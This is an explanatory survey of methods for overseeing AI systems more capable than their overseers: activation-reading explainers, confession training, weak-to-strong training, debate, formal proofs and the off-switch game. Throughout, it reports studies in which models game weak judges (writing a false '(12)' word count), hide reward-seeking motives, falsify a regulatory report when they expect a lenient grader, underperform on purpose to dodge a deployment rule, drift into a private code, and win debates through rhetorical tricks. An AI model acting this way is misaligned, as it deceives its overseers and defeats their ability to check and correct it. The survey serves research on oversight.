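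Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of the answers in these were right. Out of 1,000 questions, an overseer would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones with the filter, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without it. But the filter cannot remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as one that comes from its general knowledge.

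### Explanations that need no answer key

Oracles learn to answer questions from examples with known answers, so researchers can train them only on facts they can establish. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. If its attempt is R(z), the verbaliser's reward is

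−‖h − R(z)‖².

This training doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is true, so Theorem 5.2, which concerns an evaluator's feedback on answers, doesn't cover it. But the reward doesn't require the text to mean what a reader would take it to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers now start both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. When they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

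The explanations still contain made-up details. One explanation, for a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about its details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred across neighbouring words. They tested this on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The pattern may differ for claims about what the model is thinking.

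Sometimes an explanation leads to evidence that people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model suspected that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

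The researchers also used the method to study whether a model believes it is being tested, which nobody can observe. They could not check the explanations directly, so they compared them across conditions that should affect the belief. Signs of the belief were more common in tests than in real use, became rarer in most cases when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell when they altered the model's activations in the corresponding direction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed these signs on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

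These percentages are the share of responses in which at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, showed signs of the belief. They do not measure how strongly or how often the model holds the belief. If 1% of a response's tokens showed signs of it, the sample would miss the belief 61% of the time. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the method detected the belief less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the sample missed the relevant passage.

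Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of an explanation affects what the model does. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward and then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned the original and edited text back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes of the same kind. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because editing a belief that the explanation had invented should not change behaviour in the predicted direction.

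Auditing a model for a hidden motive is harder. In one test, an AI auditor examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in reward models while hiding this motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. An overseer who relied on one such audit would usually miss the motive. The method also produces hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it takes too much compute for continuous monitoring.

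### Changing what training generalises to

Developers can also try to make honest answers the more likely result of training, rather than reading the agent's internal state. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a way to study this, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model is trained on those labels, and researchers measure whether the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak one. If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the strong model 82%, and a strong model trained on correct labels 90%, then training on the weak model's labels has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%.

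Harris and colleagues note that strong students corrected some of their teachers' errors but copied others, and that systematic errors are the most likely to be copied. The researchers in these experiments had the correct labels and withheld them from the student, so they could tell how much it had corrected. People supervising an agent that knows more than they do would not know which of their errors it had copied.

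Evaluation-conditioned training deals with systematic errors by describing the evaluator to the model. Each training example has a label for how good its evaluator is, and when the model is used after training, the label describes an ideal evaluator. The arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues shows why this could work. The model sees a one-digit sum with a user's answer and judges whether the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model gets 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s measures how easily the evaluator can be swayed. If the answer is right, the model gets the larger of 1 and s points for accepting it and none for rejecting it.

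During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that isn't given s therefore gains nothing on average by rejecting wrong answers, and it risks losing points by rejecting right ones. A model given s as a label can learn to reject wrong answers when s is below 1 and accept them when s is above 1. Harris and colleagues then tested this model with a label of 0, outside the training range, which reduced false agreement in most runs.

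The researchers also trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore prevented only part of the bias that this training caused.

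In both experiments, people could tell what a good answer was. When nobody can check a fact, there are no correct examples to show a model what "ideal evaluator" means, and the model could take it to mean the most careful human expert. The method also teaches a model to behave differently for different evaluators. In the arithmetic experiment, false agreement rose again when labels described a more easily swayed evaluator. If an agent discovers during deployment that its real overseer is easy to fool, it may stop following the label.

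Højmark and colleagues give a reason to take this risk seriously. Besides testing whether models break promises, they ran a test in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. The late version of o3 was again more willing to be dishonest when it believed its grader would reward dishonesty. The researchers warn that such a model might keep its promises only because it thinks someone is grading honesty. To test for this, developers can leave the label unchanged, give the agent other evidence that its overseer is weak, and see whether its answers change.

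### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to answer the user and then write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

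OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it confessed depends on how often it broke instructions. With 44 unconfessed violations in 1,000 answers, the model would have confessed 91% of the time if it broke instructions in 500 answers, but only 56% of the time if it broke them in 100.

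In one experiment, the same weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. During training, the model's answers became less accurate while the judge rated them more highly. Its confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation.

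In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why honesty can earn a model more reward by comparing how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to admit a fault. Suppose a false denial convinces the judge 50% of the time. If the model can instead point to a sentence with the wrong number of words, and the judge accepts this admission 90% of the time, honesty earns more reward. The judge only has to verify the fault the model pointed out, rather than find it by itself.

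When people cannot verify an admission, a model can get more reward by denying that anything went wrong. Suppose the vault's system has used a fact about transistors to fake the camera picture. If the judge accepts "nothing went wrong" 99% of the time but understands and accepts the true explanation only 80% of the time, denial gets more reward. A reader's reply to Barak and colleagues similarly objects that a model may confess only what a human would have noticed, and that the claim that nothing worse happened is as hard to check as the original work. The same reader expects confessions to help while models are still bad at predicting which lies will succeed.

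Barak and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused about the instructions or had not noticed its mistake. It may also answer people's questions without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. On a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

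Two related methods change what the model is trained to admit or which weights produce the report. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit factual mistakes, then questions them about hidden objectives the researchers gave them. Questioning detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding every hidden objective with no false alarms. The model without this training lied and scored 0. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of additional weights to report honestly, and developers switch these weights off while the model does its ordinary work. Training them therefore cannot change how the model does that work, whereas confession training changes weights the model uses for both work and reporting.

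Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model without a planted quirk made a specific, alarming and false confession. The paper also tested 14 models with planted quirks, and how often they confessed depended heavily on the quirk and the wording of the question. An overseer should therefore put the same questions to harmless models and ask for verifiable evidence for any confession.

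Training a model specifically to detect misbehaviour may add little to general honesty training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an observer trained this way with a model given general honesty training and prompted to be honest. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, only 0.023 higher than the other model's. It was better at detecting reward hacking but worse at detecting flattery.

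### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals, as an alternative to training an agent and then questioning it. One part would produce theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The 2026 version, introduced earlier, learns to treat "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements.

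Suppose that 10% of the warehouse's beams sag too slightly for inspectors to see, and that inspectors write "sound" about 95% of beams whether or not they sag. The drone then scans one beam and detects a laser pattern that is nine times as common over sagging beams as over others. The probability that this beam sags rises from 10% to 50%, while the probability that an inspector will write "sound" stays at 95%. A system that only imitates inspectors will answer "sound", but one that distinguishes what inspectors write from whether the beam sags can report the 50% probability.

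The results of Friedl and colleagues also apply to Scientist AI. A system without goals has no reason to deceive people to achieve something, but it can still be an evaluation simulator, because that requires no motive.

Developers can mark a statement as true only if somebody has established it, so the system could learn that "true" means "what a careful investigator would conclude". Bengio and colleagues argue that the training avoids this. To test their claim, researchers would need cases in which careful investigators were wrong and the system had enough evidence to know better. It would be a warning sign if the system's probabilities followed the investigators' reports even when its own measurements contradicted them.

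### Withheld facts and uncheckable ones

Most of the experiments used facts that somebody could establish.

| Method | Fact in the test | Who could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | A secret word, instruction or user's gender | The researchers, who planted it |
| Natural language autoencoders | A hidden motive | The researchers, who planted it |
| Natural language autoencoders | Whether a model believes it is being tested | Nobody directly |
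| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Answers the weak teacher got wrong | The researchers, who had the correct labels |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Whether a one-digit sum is correct | Anyone |
| Confessions | Whether an answer followed its instructions | A stronger evaluator, in the word-count test |

Only the work on whether a model believes it is being tested concerned a fact that no one could check. The researchers could show that their measure changed in the expected direction, but not that it was right in any particular case.

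The warehouse company can still use withheld facts to rule out bad methods. Suppose it loads 20 beams and the drone correctly reports every sag. The true error rate on such beams could still be as high as 14%, since a method that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 tests. The company would learn more by also asking about beams nobody has measured and sending a surveyor to check the answers later. A drone that repeats what people currently believe would do badly on these beams, while one that predicts what the surveyor will find would do well. The second drone's answers are also the honest ones as long as the surveyor measures accurately.

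For a space that no surveyor can ever reach, the company could compare the drone's own report with a reading of its activations. Suppose the report misses a hidden fault 20% of the time and the reading misses it 30% of the time. Both would miss it only 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time if they share a weakness. A shared weakness is plausible because both methods have to describe what the drone registered in words people already use, which may not fit it.

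## Helping people check findings they could not have made

Sending a surveyor to every beam would defeat the purpose of having a drone, so an inspector usually has to judge from the drone's evidence whether to believe a finding. There may be too much evidence to read, or it may depend on concepts that people don't have. Dividing up the reading can solve the first problem but not the second, because an inspector who doesn't understand a pattern in the laser data won't come to understand it by seeing it repeatedly.

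### Dividing a finding into smaller questions

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones until a person can answer each one. For example, "Is this roof safe?" might be split into a question about each beam, and then into narrower questions, such as whether one beam's reading changed between March and June. Splitting up a long report this way can produce more questions than anyone has time to answer, so the overseer needs a way to choose which ones to answer.

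An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work and points them out to the overseer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each debater earns its reward by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which depends on how a software library behaves. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is running, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of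 the program.

In theory, debate can save a judge a great deal of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The result assumes ideal debaters, who never overlook a winning move.

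### Debates about a passage the judge cannot see

In the best-known experiment on debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, each with a difficult question and two possible answers. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge read their arguments but not the story.

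For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model that has read the story argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who judged debates were almost as accurate as earlier readers, who had the text in front of them and scored 89%. Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher than 89% on the questions they selected for the debates, however. Judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

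Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancies. The consultancy result matters because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. However, the experiment probably overstates the everyday risk, because an ordinary assistant does not argue for a wrong answer half the time.

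Much of the success depended on verified quotations. When a debater quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified if it matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In tests with a language model as judge, accuracy fell when debaters argued without quotations and was highest when they gave only quotations. The debaters' own arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

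### When only one party made the observation

Both of Khan's debaters had read the story, and the program that checked their quotations had a copy of it. When a drone scans the space behind a wall, there may be no other agent that has observed the space and no separate record to check the drone's report against.

If the drone's raw readings still exist, the company can come close to the conditions of the experiment by storing them where the drone cannot alter them, giving a second AI system access, and having a program check every figure that either system cites. Debate can then settle whether the report follows from the readings, but not whether the readings are accurate.

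If none of the drone's readings survive, an opponent can only test whether its report is consistent with itself and with other records. Suppose the inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that a report is genuine, and that an invented report would contradict the building's records 60% of the time. If the opponent searches the records and finds no contradiction, that chance rises to 91%. But a drone that has read the same records can invent a report that fits them. If only 5% of its invented reports contradict the records, finding no contradiction raises the chance only to 81%, however well both sides argue.

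### Later experiments

Khan's judges benefited partly because the debaters found the relevant passages for them. When judges can already see everything, the gains are smaller and less dependable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

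The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test both conditions on cases with known answers before relying on a critic.

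Results with people are positive but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific topics on which about half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above guessing between two answers, while a consultant gave no improvement. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gives no evidence that this increase was more than chance. Results with AI judges were mixed. For example, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be chance.

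Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. If 70% of judges would otherwise name the culprit, tricks by the side accusing an innocent suspect would lower this to about 61%. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training that rewards a debater for winning would also select for tricks that change verdicts.

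Debate training can still do better than training without an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward rose while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

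Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training with debate continued. This is the more useful result, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and may train past that point. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

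*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI advisers work together instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can verify, and the paper reports an average gain in accuracy of 12.9%. This approach relies less on the judge's ability to see through rhetoric, but the advisers must be willing to reveal the point that would decide the question against them.

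### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent cannot find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments. Suppose both debaters know that one of an argument's 100 steps is false, but neither can tell which. If the opponent has to name the false step, it has a 1% chance of being right.

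In prover-estimator debate, the method in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, one debater (the prover) divides the claim into parts, and its opponent (the estimator) gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is only 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the argument. The prover can't fix this by pointing to an error in the estimates, because it doesn't know where the false step is either.

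However, a correct argument can also lose if it needs all 100 steps to be certain. The prover therefore has to find a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities would not overturn. For example, an argument that needs any 60 of 100 pieces of evidence would easily survive if each piece were estimated to be 99% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of them found and corrected the error.

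*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question instead of an average over many. Suppose an AI system claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support its conclusion, and it lists 66 of them. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. An opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false entry, and 11 random picks give at least a 95% chance. If the system claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The method lets the opponent object that such a claim is too sensitive, and the system then loses.

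Having an opponent choose which parts to check saves more work when each part has to be divided again. Three levels of division into 99 parts produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the opponent has a one in four chance of choosing a false part at each level, it reaches a false claim at the bottom in one run out of 64 on average, so 191 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Debate works only if a person can recognise a false claim once the argument has been broken into its smallest steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate also has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if 40 of the 66 papers use the same faulty dataset, each may look sound to the judge, and counting them as independent evidence makes the conclusion seem much better supported than it is.

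### What a proof has that a measurement lacks

Mathematics offers a stronger kind of check, because a computer can verify a proof written in the programming language Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the proofs no computer has checked.

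People still have work to do after software has checked a proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that let an absurd proof appear valid, because two ways of running the same function gave different answers. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Even without the fix, a standard command would have exposed the trick by listing the extra assumption the proof relied on.

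An overseer cannot confirm a laser reading by running a command. A digital signature can show which scanner produced a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a faulty scanner can produce a validly signed file of wrong readings. To check the readings themselves, the overseer has to rely on repeated measurements, independent instruments and predictions that people can test later.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error. If a single scan of a beam is typically off by 2 millimetres, the average of 16 scans is typically off by 0.5. But if the scanner always reads 3 millimetres too high, the average will be too high by the same amount.

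An independent instrument can expose that kind of error. Suppose 5% of beams sag, and the drone flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. A beam it flags has a 49% chance of sagging. If a different kind of instrument with the same error rates also flags the beam, and the two instruments' errors are independent, the chance rises to 94%. If the second instrument shares all of the drone's errors, the chance stays at 49%.

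Later events can confirm a finding that no instrument can check today. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI system that detects cancers no doctor can see on a scan. Suppose doctors find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and the system flags 48 of these and 20 others. If the doctors' findings are the standard, only 71% of the system's flags are right. If 15 of the other 20 patients have a diagnosable cancer a year later, the true figure is 93%, and the doctors missed 15 cases. Someone would have to follow up the 20 patients to learn this, and Manheim thinks that is unlikely to happen.

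Acting on a finding can also make it impossible to test. If the company reinforces every beam that the drone predicts will fail, none of them will fail, whether or not the drone was right. The company could ask the drone for a second prediction that the repair doesn't affect, such as what engineers will find when they cut out a piece of the old beam.

### Goals stated in terms the agent does not use

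All of these checks assume that people understand the finding. But the drone might model a roof as stress values at 40,000 points, with no variable for "safe". Even if its predictions were excellent, the inspector would not know what to ask it for.

Peter de Blanc described a version of this problem in 2011 as an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains. An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in its old model that are missing from the better model it adopts. De Blanc proposed matching the states of the two models by how actions lead from one state to another, and using the match to translate the goal.

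Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) applies the idea to a person and an AI system with different models. What people want depends mostly on latent variables in their own models. For example, they want others to actually be happy, but they observe only faces and words. An AI system that merely makes them believe others are happy has not given them what they want.

It is hard to say what a variable in a person's model corresponds to in the world or in the agent's model. Sometimes it corresponds to nothing. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, but an agent that knows there are no ghosts has nothing to improve. Other variables probably do have a match. Wentworth gives the example of trees, a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that even an alien would find useful for making predictions.

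An agent that adopts the person's model will make that model's mistakes. If it keeps its own model, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it. Asking people to rank outcomes or actions doesn't solve this problem, because their rankings reflect only what they notice and can foresee.

In the warehouse example, suppose inspectors have judged 200 roofs, and two definitions of "safe" fit every verdict. One requires every point to stay within its stress limit, and the other requires the average stress to stay below half the limit. A new roof has an average stress of 40% of the limit but one point at 130%, so it is safe only under the second definition. An engineer can say which definition the inspectors meant. The meaning is harder to settle if the inspectors describe old timber with a word such as "tired" and the drone's model separates moisture from cracking. People may never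 have decided whether a dry but cracked beam is tired, in which case the drone cannot discover the answer by studying them more closely.

A capable language model may well know what people mean by their words, but its training also has to make it act on that meaning instead of doing whatever earns approval. In a reply to Wentworth's post, one reader argues that people have preferences about how their values are translated, so no general method of matching models should decide the translation for them. On this view, the drone should show the inspectors the dry, cracked beam and let them decide how to extend their concept.

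### Teaching people the agent's concepts

People can also learn some of the agent's concepts. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already explain.

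Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new positions based on the same concepts. The concepts had no names, and the grandmasters learned them from examples alone. This is encouraging, but grandmasters are among the people best prepared to learn such concepts, and the researchers counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer.

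That scoring is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. Manheim points out that people can rank chess programs far stronger than themselves by having the programs play one another. Nothing similar shows whether a drone's concept of a weak beam is sound. An inspector could learn to agree with the drone on 95% of new scans while both are wrong about the same beams. The company would need to check the inspector's judgments against what engineers find when they later take the beams apart.

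John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people and machines need new words because existing ones fit machine concepts badly. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One such word let users control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied. People already understood both ideas, so these experiments show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. It is harder to teach a person an unfamiliar machine concept. An inspector who uses the drone's new word fluently but can't predict which beams the drone will apply it to may not have understood the concept.

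### Studying the people who judge

Debate, critics and new vocabulary all leave the last decision to a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wants researchers to study the people making that decision much more closely. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that varies with context, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the human making the final decision is fast becoming the least reliable part of the process.

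Debate theory gives another reason to study judges. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than theirs on this class of problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but not how they reach them. A substantially better method would have to use knowledge of how people judge, such as which kinds of claim they get wrong.

The warehouse company can learn some of this itself. It could mix 200 beams with a known sag into its inspectors' ordinary work, attach false reports to half of them and accurate reports to the rest, and add the drone's written explanation to a random half of each group. If inspectors accept 15% of the false reports that have no explanation and 30% of those that have one, the explanations are making them worse at catching errors, and the company should show them only the measurements.

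## Deciding when the agent should act, ask or stop

An agent often has to act before anyone can check what it has found. If the drone detects a sagging beam above a busy aisle, it can close the aisle at once, ask an inspector, or do nothing. Asking takes time, and the inspector has less information about the beam than the drone does. But the inspector may know other things that matter, such as which deliveries have to leave that afternoon.

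### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, the agent wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. Acting without waiting amounts to disabling the off switch, because the person never gets to use it.

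Suppose that closing the aisle is worth 10 points if no urgent delivery needs it and −10 if one does, and that the drone puts the chance of the good case at 60%. Closing the aisle without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the drone waits and the inspector always decides correctly, the inspector prevents the bad closures and the average rises to 6. The drone therefore gains 4 points by waiting. In general, the incentive to wait is

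Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, and E stands for an average over the agent's beliefs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person allows every good action and refuses every bad one. Δ is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% confident of one, because the model has no penalty for waiting and the person's decision can only remove mistakes.

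The result changes when the person can make mistakes. If the inspector decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the drone should act alone once e is above 40%. A drone that was 95% sure would get 9 by acting alone and 9.5 − 10e by waiting, so it would stop waiting once e was above 5%. When the stakes are equal either way, the agent defers only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be when acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

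They also derive a formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow the real value closely. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the person is not fully rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

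An agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. If it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it chooses worse actions to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

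The person in the off-switch game knows everything that matters, unlike an inspector standing under a beam. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent and the person separate observations of the state. Both still want the same thing and reason perfectly.

In their File Deletion game, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether its code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

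| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allows it. The four cells then yield 0, 0, −1 and 5, an average of 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only when it has modern code. The legacy cells then yield 3 and −1. In the modern cells, the person refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows the code on version 2.0, which yields 5. The average is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The improvement comes from the cell with legacy code and version 1.0, where the person, who cannot see the code, would have refused a useful deletion.

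Asking is still valuable in this game. An agent that never asked would earn only 1/2, because modern code is worth 0 on average when nobody knows the version. Under the best policy, the person can also infer from the request that the code is modern, because they know the agent asks only about modern code.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait without losing value if its observations add nothing to what the person knows about the state. They also prove that the agent can do equally well by never waiting if the person's observations add nothing to what the agent knows. Both results hold even if neither the person nor the agent sees the full state. The person's preferences count as one of their observations, so a drone that knows far more about beams than the inspector still has reason to ask if it doesn't know how much the inspector minds a late delivery.

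### Why more information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues use a second version of the game to show that an agent does not always defer more as the person learns more. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
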